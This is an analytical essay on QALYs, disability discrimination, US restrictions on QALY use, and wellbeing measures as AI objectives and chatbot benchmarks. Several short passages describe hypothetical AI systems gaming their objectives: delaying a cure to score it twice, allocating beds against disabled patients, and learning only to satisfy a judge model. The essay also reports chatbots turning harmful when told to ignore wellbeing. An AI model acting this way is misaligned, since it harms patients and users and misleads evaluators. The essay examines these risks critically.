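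Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995) by asking which rule self-interested people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be disabled. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being Maya or Tom, and the surgeons have time for only one operation. If the surgeons toss a coin, she can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 4 QALYs. If they always choose Tom, she can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, so self-interest favours the rule that always chooses Tom.

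The calculation is sound if the weights measure how much each life is worth to the person living it, but it doesn't settle what is fair. Someone in the same position would also want surgeons to favor the rich over the poor, or the happily married over the lonely, if those lives go better, and few people would accept that as a hospital rule.

If, as Harris argues, only the wish to go on living counts, someone who would gain a month has the same claim to treatment as someone who would gain forty years. Most people think the size of the benefit matters, at least when the difference is that large. If Harris's supporters agree, they have to explain why a shorter life expectancy may count against a patient when a lower quality of life may not. They could reply that other people can count the years Maya would gain, but only she can judge how good those years would be. That is a good reason to ignore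 moderate differences in quality, but it is less persuasive when the patient would be permanently unconscious.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare*, describes a wider conflict between two beliefs that many ethicists hold: that health care should be cost-effective, and that it shouldn't discriminate against old or disabled people. If "cost-effective" means producing the most QALYs for the money, it is hard to see how a health service could do both.

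### The QALY trap

Elizabeth Barnes, who defends disabled people's reports of their own wellbeing, makes the more radical complaint in *The Minority Body* (2016). Barnes argues that physical disability is a "mere difference" that, like being gay, puts people in a minority but doesn't by itself make them worse off. Barnes accepts that disabled people often fare worse, but attributes much of this to prejudice and to a world designed for other bodies. On this view, a disability can also have particular drawbacks. Maya can't go hill walking, for example, but most ways of living rule out some good things and make room for others.

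One objection is that if paralysis is a mere difference, causing it doesn't seem wrong. Barnes replies that drastically changing people's bodies without their consent is wrong, and that adjusting to the change is hard even if life afterwards is just as good.

On this view, a year with paralysis should have a weight of 1, at least once the person has adjusted. Maya's ten years would then count for 10 QALYs, the same as Tom's. But with a weight of 1, curing paralysis would add no QALYs, a problem health economists call the "QALY trap".

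The trap is the extreme case of the trade-off between using patients' weights and using the public's. If a year with paralysis has weight w, extending Maya's life by ten years gains 10w QALYs, and curing her paralysis for ten years that she would have lived anyway gains 10 × (1 − w). The two gains add up to 10, so any change in w that raises one lowers the other.

On Barnes's view, preventing paralysis still has some value. Suppose an injection given after a spinal injury prevents paralysis, and that people who don't get it take three years to adjust to using a wheelchair. If the weight is 0.6 for those three years and 1 afterwards, the injection is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 QALYs to someone with 40 years to live. If the weight stays at 0.6, it is worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 QALYs. A health service that used the lower figure would spend far less on such injections than most newly injured patients would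 want.

Many people want to say both that Maya has an equal claim to be saved and that a cure would be valuable to her. These views are consistent, because how much better it would be to walk is a separate question from how strong a claim someone has to rescue. The trap arises because economists use the same weight to answer both questions.

### Giving every added year the same value

The equal-value measure, or evLY, is an attempt to separate those questions. It comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. Analysts count improvements in quality as usual during the years that a patient would have lived anyway. They then give every further year the same weight, whatever the patient's health:

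evLYs gained = quality gained in existing years + 0.851 × years added.

The 0.851 is the average quality weight of the American public. The two measures give these scores to some possible treatments for Maya and Tom:

| Result of treatment | QALYs | evLYs |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is cured for ten years that she would have lived anyway | 4 | 4 |
| Maya lives ten more years with paralysis | 6 | 8.5 |
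| Tom lives ten more years in full health | 10 | 8.5 |
| Maya lives ten more years and is cured for all of them | 10 | 8.5 |

Under the evLY, saving Maya counts for as much as saving Tom, and a cure keeps its value during the years she would have lived anyway. But the trap remains for added years. As the last row shows, ten added years score 8.5 with or without paralysis, so a drug that saved Maya's life and also let her walk would score no better than one that only saved her life.

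The score also depends on timing. Suppose surgeons save Maya's life this year, for 8.5 evLYs, and doctors cure her paralysis next month. By then she would live the ten years with or without the cure, so the cure adds nearly 4 more. The total is about 12.5, compared with 8.5 for doing both at once. A committee would notice this is absurd, but an AI that maximized evLYs would have a reason to delay the cure so that it counted separately.

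If all added years get the same value, years the patient doesn't want get it too. Ten years in a state she considers worse than being dead would also score 8.5.

*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) compares the evLY with other proposed replacements for the QALY. One is "healthy years in total", which scores length and quality of life separately and adds the scores, so better health still counts during the years a treatment adds. Economists could also give extra weight to people who are worse off, but they would then have to decide how much.

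### How often do disabled patients lose out?

Disabled patients can also gain more QALYs than others from the same treatment. Suppose an arthritis drug raises the weight of severely disabled patients from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of mildly affected patients from 0.8 to 0.9. Over ten years, each severely disabled patient gains 3 QALYs and each mildly affected patient gains 1. Many economists reject the charge of discrimination mainly because people in poor health have more room to improve.

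Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, first constructed five scenarios in which a treatment affected the survival or quality of life of disabled and non-disabled patients differently. Neither group had a general advantage. The result depended on how much each group's quality-of-life weights and years of life changed. They then searched a registry of published cost-effectiveness analyses for studies of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease that reported disabled patients separately. In 9 of the 11 studies they found, the disabled group gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was both more effective and cheaper than the alternative.

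This is decent evidence against the broad claim that QALYs always work against disabled people, but much weaker evidence about life extension. Arthritis drugs mostly relieve pain and stiffness, so we learn little from analyses of them about how QALYs value a longer life with a disability. Diabetes and kidney disease kill people, but the sickest patients may gain more QALYs because treatment gives them more extra years, which would hide any lower value on each year. Any one of the three favourable results was enough to count towards the 9, and a lower cost per QALY may only mean that treating disabled patients saves more money elsewhere.

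Harris objects to how QALYs treat disabled patients who gain the same number of years as non-disabled patients but remain disabled. The calculation necessarily gives them fewer QALYs, and published analyses can show only how often this happens. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced that the study found no evidence that QALYs "inherently" disadvantage disabled people, but disabled people could still lose heavily in some diseases.

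Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that weakens boys' muscles from early childhood, may be one of those diseases. Boys with it lose the ability to walk, then the use of their arms, and usually die young. ICER's model, which gives a median life expectancy of 24 with standard care, uses a weight of 0.73 in the early walking stage, 0.64 in the late walking stage, 0.21 when boys can no longer walk, and 0.18 in the last stage. Many boys with a weight of 0.21 can still write, use a computer and go to school, so a reader could reasonably object to the weights themselves, apart from the issue of life extension.

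Two studies used this model to work out the highest price at which a drug would be cost-effective. In *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues (2024) imagined a drug that delays both decline and death. If a QALY was valued at $150,000 or more, the highest cost-effective price was 98% lower for 13-year-old boys who could no longer walk than for 5-year-old boys who could. At $100,000 or less, the drug wasn't cost-effective for the older boys even if it was free.

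Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, then separated the two effects. They compared three imaginary drugs that each produce a ten-year delay. All the gains are discounted at 3% a year:

| The drug delays | QALYs, age 5, walking | evLYs, age 5, walking | QALYs, age 13, not walking | evLYs, age 13, not walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
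| Decline and death | 4.62 | 7.53 | 1.32 | 5.33 |
| Decline only | 3.38 | 3.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Death only | 0.88 | 4.15 | 1.10 | 5.20 |

The drug that delays only death shows the effect of the weights most clearly. It gives the younger boys 4.88 more years after discounting, all in the last stage of the disease. These years are worth 0.88 QALYs at a weight of 0.18, but 4.15 at the evLY's weight of 0.851.

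Medical costs during the added years make the result worse. They total $218,901, or about $45,000 a year, excluding the drug itself. That is about $249,000 per QALY, so the drug would fail at every threshold up to $200,000 even if it were free. If the weight were 1, the same care would cost only $45,000 per QALY. The low weight therefore accounts for most of the high cost per QALY, but not all of it. With evLYs, the drug still fails at a threshold of $50,000, because the care costs about $53,000 per evLY. People who need expensive care can lose out even when everyone's added years count equally.

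Sedita and colleagues found that a drug that delays only decline is worth more than one that delays both decline and death. At $100,000 per QALY, the acceptable price is about $29,300 a year for the first drug and $18,900 for the second. On these figures, the second drug is worth less because the boys who take it live longer.

This result is real, but it depends partly on the fact that they give a price per year of treatment, and boys who live longer take the drug for longer. Multiplying by the years of treatment gives a lifetime price. By that measure, delaying decline alone is still worth more at $100,000 per QALY (about $448,000 compared with $381,000), but delaying both is worth more at $200,000 (about $843,000 compared with $786,000). The drug that delays both also yields the most QALYs at either age, so the paradox comes from weighing the cost of care against the QALYs. An AI that maximized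 QALYs would run into it if it had a fixed budget, but not if its spending were unlimited.

Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne, also has an interest in the result. Three of the studies' five authors, Lauren Sedita, Alexa Klimchak and Katherine Gooch, work for the company, and the other two, Eleanor Perfetto and Daniel Malone, have been consultants to it. It also designed and funded the 2026 analysis. The arithmetic is easy to check and is correct. The company's interest matters more for the choice of example, since few diseases combine such low weights with such expensive care.

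The older boys' low scores aren't all due to discrimination, either. A drug that halts decline preserves much more health in a boy who can still walk than in one who has already lost most of his movement. This is why evLYs narrow the gap between the two groups but don't close it. Still, the studies show that QALYs can give very little value to keeping severely disabled people alive, and Ma and colleagues' 11 analyses don't contradict that.

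### From Oregon to Medicare

American law has restricted such calculations more than British law has. The history begins with Oregon's plan to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked 709 condition-treatment pairs and planned to cover the first 587. It based the ranking partly on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 residents rated how much various symptoms and limitations would reduce their quality of life.

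In August 1992 the federal health department refused permission. It objected that the plan was based partly on the idea that a disabled person's life is worth less than others', which would breach the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey results, and federal officials approved a revised plan in 1993. They also made the state stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients free of symptoms. The Pioneer Institute, a think tank critical of QALYs, considers such criteria discriminatory in themselves. Someone with a permanent disability may never be free of symptoms, however well the treatment works.

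The Affordable Care Act of 2010 turned the objection into a general rule for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The health secretary may not use a QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2023) notes that this ban isn't limited to life extension. But the ban applies only to thresholds, so it doesn't stop researchers from calculating QALYs or private insurers from consulting the results.

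In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, published *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*. It found enough evidence of discrimination "to warrant concern", including limited access to life-saving drugs in countries that often use QALYs. ICER replied that QALYs reward treatments for seriously ill people because those patients have the most to gain, and that it already published the evLY to guard against undervaluing their added years. The first point doesn't address the Duchenne patients whose treatment would only extend their lives. The second is stronger, and the council's later brief on alternatives to the QALY includes the evLY.

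Some campaigners object to QALYs even when the evLY is reported alongside them. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs this way still breaks the law. The practical worry is reasonable, because an insurer that sees both numbers can still act on whichever one justifies paying less.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, under which Medicare negotiates the prices of some drugs, includes a more recent restriction that concentrates on life extension. Lakdawalla and Doctor explain that officials may not use standard QALYs or other methods that discriminate against people who are old, disabled or terminally ill when they set those prices. Kansteiner (2026), in *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*, reports that the agency that runs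 Medicare wrote the negotiation programme into its regulations in November 2026.

The other measure, a federal regulation of May 2024, covers organizations that receive money from the health department, including most hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars them from denying people equal access to care by using "any measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of life extension because of disability. Families USA (2024), a health care campaign group, read the draft regulation as banning only methods that discount life extension, and asked the department to confirm that evLYs would remain legal. On that reading, a hospital could still use quality weights to compare two painkillers.

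In January 2026 nine states asked a court in Texas to block all of the 2024 disability rules, including the ban on discounting life extension. According to DREDF, the court's final judgment of 23 September struck out only the parts about letting disabled people receive services in the community. The ban therefore remains in force, although the states could bring their other claims again.

Attempts to go further have stalled. On 7 February 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban QALYs and "similar measures" from all federal health programmes, but it never became law. The vote split along party lines, and Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reports that a leading Democrat called the bill a "Trojan horse" against the government's efforts to lower drug prices. A similar bill, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, went to committee on 10 June 2025 and had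 made no further progress a year later. Disabled people and drug companies both have reasons to oppose QALYs, so it is often hard to tell whose interests a ban would mainly serve.

Foreign QALYs may also affect American prices. A Medicare trial will tie the rebates drug companies pay to prices in 19 countries, including the United Kingdom (Grossi, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). It starts on 1 January 2027 in areas with a quarter of the beneficiaries. PIPC (2026), a coalition of patient and disability groups, argues that the trial appears to violate the QALY ban. The economic argument has some merit, since NICE's threshold affects what companies can charge in Britain. The legal argument seems weaker, because Medicare itself would not apply a QALY threshold. The drug industry's trade body sued in October to stop the trial, mainly on the separate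 ground that the agency that runs Medicare lacks the authority to conduct it (Grossi, 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*).

### When an AI chooses between patients

Defenders of QALYs often reply that health services use them to compare treatments, not people. NICE decides whether the health service should offer the operation to everyone with Maya and Tom's heart condition, using the average benefit across all those patients. If it approves the operation, both are eligible, regardless of Maya's quality weight.

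This is a good reply for common conditions such as heart disease, where disabled patients are a small part of a large group. It is less convincing for Duchenne, because everyone who would take the drug is disabled or soon will be. A decision about the drug is therefore also a decision about a group of disabled people.

The reply fails almost completely if an AI uses QALYs to allocate care person by person. A hospital could use such a system to give the next intensive-care bed to the patient with the most expected QALYs. The AI would estimate Maya's own weight instead of averaging hers with other people's. She would need a remaining life expectancy of nearly 17 years (10/0.6) to match Tom's ten. If their life expectancies were equal, the bed would always go to Tom, or to any other patient with a weight above 0.6, even if the difference were only 0.01.

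Hiding Maya's disability from the AI might not help. If the system predicts patients' future health from their records, her prescriptions and past appointments could reveal much the same information. Switching to evLYs would not make the choice neutral either. If her paralysis meant that she would live only eight more years, she would score 6.8 to Tom's 8.5, even though evLYs count each year equally.

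QALYs would also be a poor evaluation target for this system. Suppose 100 people like Maya and 100 like Tom need the operation, and the hospital can perform only 100. If it treats 50 from each group, the patients gain 50 × 6 + 50 × 10 = 800 QALYs. If the AI gives all 100 operations to people like Tom, they gain 1,000. An evaluator who looked only at the total would report a 25% improvement.

The hospital could instead require that a lasting disability not lower anyone's chance of life-saving treatment. In the United States, the 2024 regulation probably already requires something close to this, since an AI that ranked patients by QALYs would be a "tool" that discounts life extension. To check compliance, the evaluator would have to compare how often disabled and non-disabled patients with similar medical needs get a bed, which the QALY total doesn't show.

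## How are health and wellbeing measures used in AI systems now?

Researchers mostly build QALY-based AI systems to choose treatments for an individual patient rather than to choose between patients. These systems search for the treatment plan expected to yield the most QALYs, so the QALY is their objective. Outside medicine, developers mostly use wellbeing measures as evaluation targets, though some researchers now propose making human flourishing itself the objective.

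### Choosing doses to maximize QALYs

*From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* describes a model that adjusts drug doses for older people with cancer. The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices with uncertain results. Its eight states combine the patient's condition (fit or frail), latest test result (favourable or unfavourable) and current dose (full or reduced). The actions are changes of dose, and the reward is the number of QALYs gained in each period, which rises as symptoms ease and falls with side effects.

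To find the best plan, the program gives each state s a value V(s), the most QALYs the patient can expect from then on. Leaving out discounting,

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where r is the QALYs gained now and P is the probability of moving to each next state s′. The program recalculates these values until they stop changing.

Suppose a frail patient would gain 0.08 QALYs over the next three months on a full dose, which makes her very ill, and 0.17 on a reduced dose. Afterwards she will be in either a good state, worth 2 more QALYs, or a poor one, worth 1. The full dose gives her a 60% chance of the good state and the reduced dose 55%. The full dose is worth 0.08 + 1.6 = 1.68 QALYs and the reduced dose 0.17 + 1.55 = 1.72, so the program chooses the reduced dose. If a new value set gave the side effects less weight, so that the three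 months on the full dose were worth 0.15 QALYs, the program would choose the full dose (1.75 against 1.72).

The probabilities in the cancer model come from 15,798 visit records, all from simulated patients. Its plans are therefore the best for those simulated patients, and may not be the best for real patients.

In a more ambitious example, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) describes a program that chooses among 21 levels of drug treatment for high blood pressure. Its reward is the patient's quality weight minus a small amount for the burden of taking the drugs. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average result, which can hide large differences between similar patients. Chen and Marrero therefore group patients by their risk of heart disease and find the patient in each group with the highest expected QALYs. They then move the others' predicted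 results towards that patient's until the gap is within a set tolerance. The program thus maximizes QALYs subject to a limit on how much they may differ between similar patients.

Chen and Marrero report that their method produces more QALYs, and more consistent ones, than earlier reinforcement learning methods. But they scored the program on its own objective, as the colon cancer researchers did, so the result is weak evidence about real patients. Also, the best-placed patient in a group may do well for reasons the treatment can't reproduce, such as an unusually high tolerance for the drugs.

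Other planning models are at a similar stage. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Markov Decision Process–Based Personalized Follow-Up Planning for Type 2 Diabetes*, used the records of 41,398 patients to plan when and how clinics should check on people with diabetes, then estimated how cost-effective the plans would be over 12 months. These estimates are projections, and nobody yet knows what would happen if clinics followed the plans.

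Like the radiotherapy program, these systems are fairly safe because they can take only a few kinds of action. A program that can only change a dose can't persuade patients to report better health on the EQ-5D, turn away people who are hard to treat, or lobby for a value set that gives the same answers higher scores. At worst it picks the wrong dose, which a doctor can notice.

A short list of actions doesn't remove every flaw in the measure. If stopping treatment is one of the actions and some states have negative weights, the program can still count an earlier death as a gain. The designers also have to build in any limit they care about. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (Maass and Kim, 2017) models treatments that doctors can safely give only once, such as whole-brain radiotherapy, by having a second use send the simulated patient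 straight to the worst possible state. Its reward is a score from 0 to 100 rather than QALYs, but the method would work with either. Maass and Kim also found that changing the reward function changed which treatment was best, so the choice of measure matters even with only three actions.

### Standards and design methods

The first formal guidance outside medicine was IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing, published in 2020 by the engineers' association IEEE. Developers identify the people their system affects, choose indicators in areas such as health, work, community and the environment, collect data, and use the results to improve the system. They repeat the process after release. The standard doesn't combine the indicators into a single score, which makes them hard for an AI to maximize. It is also voluntary, and a company can follow the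 whole procedure and still do little about a bad result.

Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) is mainly about recommender systems, the programs that decide what people see on social media and video sites. Stray proposed that a company choose a wellbeing metric with the help of the affected community, then use it to judge managers, to steer the algorithm, or both. The metric becomes an evaluation target for the system if it is used to judge managers, and an objective if it is used to steer the algorithm. The company would keep checking the outcome and change the metric if necessary.

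Stray's two main cases were already in use. YouTube began using surveys of viewers' satisfaction in about 2015, and Facebook changed its news feed from 2017 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Facebook said that one set of changes cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, so the company was willing to give up some engagement. But most users never answer a survey, so a platform has to predict what they would say, and its algorithm then maximizes the predicted response. The prediction can be wrong, and the survey answers themselves may not reflect wellbeing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Facebook's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract many comments.

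The "Positive AI" studies, by Willem van der Maden, Derek Lomas and colleagues, mostly at Delft University of Technology, examine why this kind of design is hard. A team has to decide what wellbeing means for its users, measure it, find changes that improve it, and adjust the system as people and circumstances change. One obstacle is that wellbeing changes over months, while an algorithm may update every day. If a video site surveyed its users every three months and updated its recommendations daily, it would make about 90 changes between surveys, and nobody could tell which of them had made people happier. The team will be tempted to optimize a faster signal instead, such as whether people finish a video, which is much like what the system was optimizing in the first place.

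### Three tests of chatbots

Language models raise the same problem in a harder form, since people use them for everything from tax questions to grief. Three recent tests try to score how well chatbots support wellbeing:

| Test | What it scores | Who or what grades | Models in the first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI Benchmark (July 2025) | Factual answers and single replies to requests for advice | An answer key, and language models playing experts | 28 |
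| HumaneBench (November 2025) | Replies to 800 scenarios under three kinds of instruction | Language models, with some scoring by people | 15 |
| ImpactBench (October 2026) | Conversations of up to six turns with a simulated user | A language model, with experts checking a sample | 10 |

All three are used to evaluate AI systems. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, which was built for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Its seven dimensions are faith and the six in VanderWeele's account of flourishing (character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and finances). VanderWeele, however, treats religious community as a route to flourishing and not as one of its main parts.

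A model gets three scores on each dimension: one for factual questions, one for advice on that topic, and one for how well its advice on other topics takes the dimension into account. A judge model scores advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Replies that are harmful or only decline to answer score zero. The score for a dimension is the geometric mean of its three scores, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, came first with 72 out of 100, and no model reached the target of 90.

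Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a high score in one area would not offset a low score in another. In practice it made little difference. The best model scored only 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else, yet its overall score was 72, compared with 73 under an ordinary average. The geometric mean lowers the overall score sharply only when one of the scores is close to zero.

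A bigger worry is that the judges seem to have rewarded advice that sounded caring and practical, regardless of how well the model answered factual health questions. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, got 23% of those questions right, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, one point more than they gave GPT-4.5 Preview, which got 75% of the same questions right.

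The score also depends on the values behind the judging criteria. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) used a revised set of 807 questions to compare the general criteria with Christian ones in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. Scores for 20 models were about 17 points lower under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower on faith. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to a secular outlook. The drop is equally good evidence that a flourishing score measures agreement with whoever wrote the criteria. The same replies would get different scores under criteria written by a Buddhist or a strict hedonist.

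HumaneBench is a chatbot benchmark from Building Humane Technology, a company founded in 2024 to promote technology that respects its users. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes the benchmark's eight principles, which include respecting users' attention, protecting their dignity and fostering healthy relationships. The benchmark tests models on scenarios such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Each model responds to the scenarios first with no special instructions, then with instructions to follow the principles, and then with instructions to disregard them. According to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025), people scored some replies and three AI models scored the rest.

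ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models tested behaved acceptably without special instructions. When told to disregard people's wellbeing, ten became actively harmful and only four kept behaving well. Telling models to put wellbeing first raised their scores by an average of 16%. The models can evidently give considerate replies, but many will stop if told to, so a developer can't treat a good default score as a constraint on how a model will behave.

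### What ImpactBench found

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria from 26 tests, including the other two, into one system. Of its 809 metrics, 460 measure helpful behaviour and 349 measure harmful behaviour. For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then played the user and pushed the chatbot towards failure. In one scenario, a student keeps demanding that the chatbot choose between two courses for them.

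Across 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour just 16.3% of the time. When a simulated student with a deadline asked for help with a psychology paper, Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay, though it refused to invent citations.

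Whether that is a failure depends partly on one's view of wellbeing. A desire theorist might count it in the chatbot's favour, because the student got exactly what they asked for. Most of the metrics are instead based on the assumption that learning and independent judgement are good for people even when they would rather skip them. That assumption is probably right for students, but less obviously right for a tired adult who wants someone else to choose a restaurant.

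The judge model's grading is reasonable but far from exact. Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and where several experts had rated the same conversation, the judge matched their majority verdict 83.3% of the time. That comparison covered only four metrics, all from HumaneBench. The experts agreed with each other on those metrics between 44% and 73% of the time, so some of the judge's errors may be cases with no clear answer. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, also graded its own conversations and those of GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same company. Terra ranked first and Luna second. They may be the best models on these metrics, but a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

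### A good reply and a better life

These tests score what a chatbot says and measure its effect on the user only indirectly. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot every evening whether to look for a new job, and each reply is kind, sets out both sides and suggests that she talk to a friend. Every conversation could pass, even if Maya now spends three hours a night with the chatbot and has stopped seeing her friends. A curt reply with the right information about grants for adapting an office might help her more but score lower.

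Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics behavioural proxies and acknowledge that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. They also warn that because the simulated users press so hard, the failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

To measure how AI systems affect people's lives, researchers have to follow users over time. One recent experiment assigned participants to chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users. After three weeks, participants with the more flattering chatbots had become less satisfied with their in-person social contact. But such studies are rare, and most compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. They also take weeks or years, and the company may have replaced the model by the time they finish.

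A test that takes an afternoon can still find obvious faults before release, but it becomes less useful once developers train on it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers use failures on autonomy, learning and dependence to train their models. This could well improve the models, but it would also make the evaluation target a training objective. A model trained against the judge might learn to support people's independence, or it might learn only to add a sentence inviting them to reflect. The developer would need a different test, preferably one with real users, to find out which it had learned.

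### Return on Flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring AI's effects on people and using the results to steer it. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen at the consultancy WTW. They divide flourishing into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Spiritual wellbeing includes meaning and hope as well as religion, and planetary wellbeing includes clean air and biodiversity. They prefer this approach to the WELLBY because a single life satisfaction score can hide a decline in one part of life.

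To get results faster, Ruan and colleagues combine surveys with data that organizations already collect, such as sickness absence, use of support services and participation in community groups. These data arrive quickly but are hard to interpret. They point out that more people using a support service may mean that more people are struggling, or that help has become easier to get.

Flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1. The return on flourishing is

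RoF = ΔF / C,

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources spent. Suppose a company spends £2 million on an AI system and its workers' average score rises from 60 to 61. The return is half a point per million pounds. The formula compares flourishing before and after, but Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that the comparison should be with what would have happened otherwise. The difference matters if the workers were about to get a pay rise anyway.

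A ratio is also a poor target to maximize. A £1,000 project that produces 1 point has twice the return of a £1 million project that produces 500, though the larger project does far more good. Return on flourishing would need a threshold like the one NICE uses for cost per QALY.

Ruan and colleagues don't propose to approve every AI project with a positive return. Under their rule, an organization should normally approve or expand a project only if it meets five conditions:

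1. Its overall return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. It does at least as well as other feasible designs.

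The first and last conditions use flourishing as an evaluation target, and the second and third use it as a constraint. Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers feel less secure and find less meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay. It would introduce the system in stages over a year, so that units still waiting could serve as a comparison group. This is a sensible trial design, but no one has yet tested the framework in the field, and the minimum levels and weights still have to be chosen.

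### The formula and the disclaimer

*Optimising for Flourishing* also includes a formula for the reward of an AI system:

R = αΠ + βF.

Here Π is what the system would ordinarily maximize, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β is supposed to move towards 1, so that flourishing becomes the main objective. But this also requires α to shrink and profit and flourishing to be measured on the same scale, and the formula includes neither condition. If α stayed at 1 and profit were counted in pounds, a few hundred pounds could outweigh any possible change in a flourishing score that runs from 0 to 100.

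Suppose these problems are solved, all six dimensions count equally, and an AI has to choose between three ways of reorganizing a company:

| Design | Change in profit | Change in flourishing | Change in relational wellbeing alone | R if α = β = 0.5 | R if α = 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15 | −2 | −2 | 6.5 | −2 |
| B | +6 | +3 | +3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| C | +6 | +4 | −12 | 5 | 4 |

With equal weights on profit and flourishing, the AI chooses A, which makes people worse off. When only flourishing counts, it chooses C, which makes people much richer (+36 on financial wellbeing) and much lonelier (−12 on relational wellbeing). If that loss took relational wellbeing below its agreed minimum, the approval rule would reject C, but an AI maximizing the reward formula would still choose it because the formula contains no minimum.

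Ruan and colleagues say repeatedly that return on flourishing is not a "ready-made universal reward function" and should not be an "autonomous scalar objective" whose maximization overrides rights. But they also call flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI and propose embedding it directly in what AI systems maximize. Treating the formula as a distant goal, and using the approval rule until researchers have tested the measure, would not reconcile these statements, because testing is not the only problem. However well researchers measure each dimension, a weighted sum lets gains in one offset losses in another, which is the danger the approval rule is meant to prevent.

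Taken literally, the disclaimer also applies to the wrong quantity. It is about return on flourishing, which comes with the five conditions, but the reward formula uses F without any conditions. The approval rule is the much better half of the proposal. A designer could try to add its minimum levels to the reward, but that would be a different formula with its own mathematical difficulties.

### Who chooses the goal

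In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also hope that AI will help people flourish, but they are warier of a single score. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can avoid every listed harm without doing anyone much good. They want AI to stay safe and also actively support flourishing, in ways that vary with context and that users decide for themselves.

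On this view, it is paternalistic for an AI to treat wellbeing as a single objective to maximize, because people should direct their own lives. Someone who wants to drink less might authorize an assistant to remind her of that when she asks it to order wine, while another user might want it just to place the order. Guidance becomes imposition when the user hasn't agreed to it. Laukkonen and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this, since their abstract lists "maximizing human flourishing" among the aims of positive alignment, but they mainly argue against giving everyone the same target.

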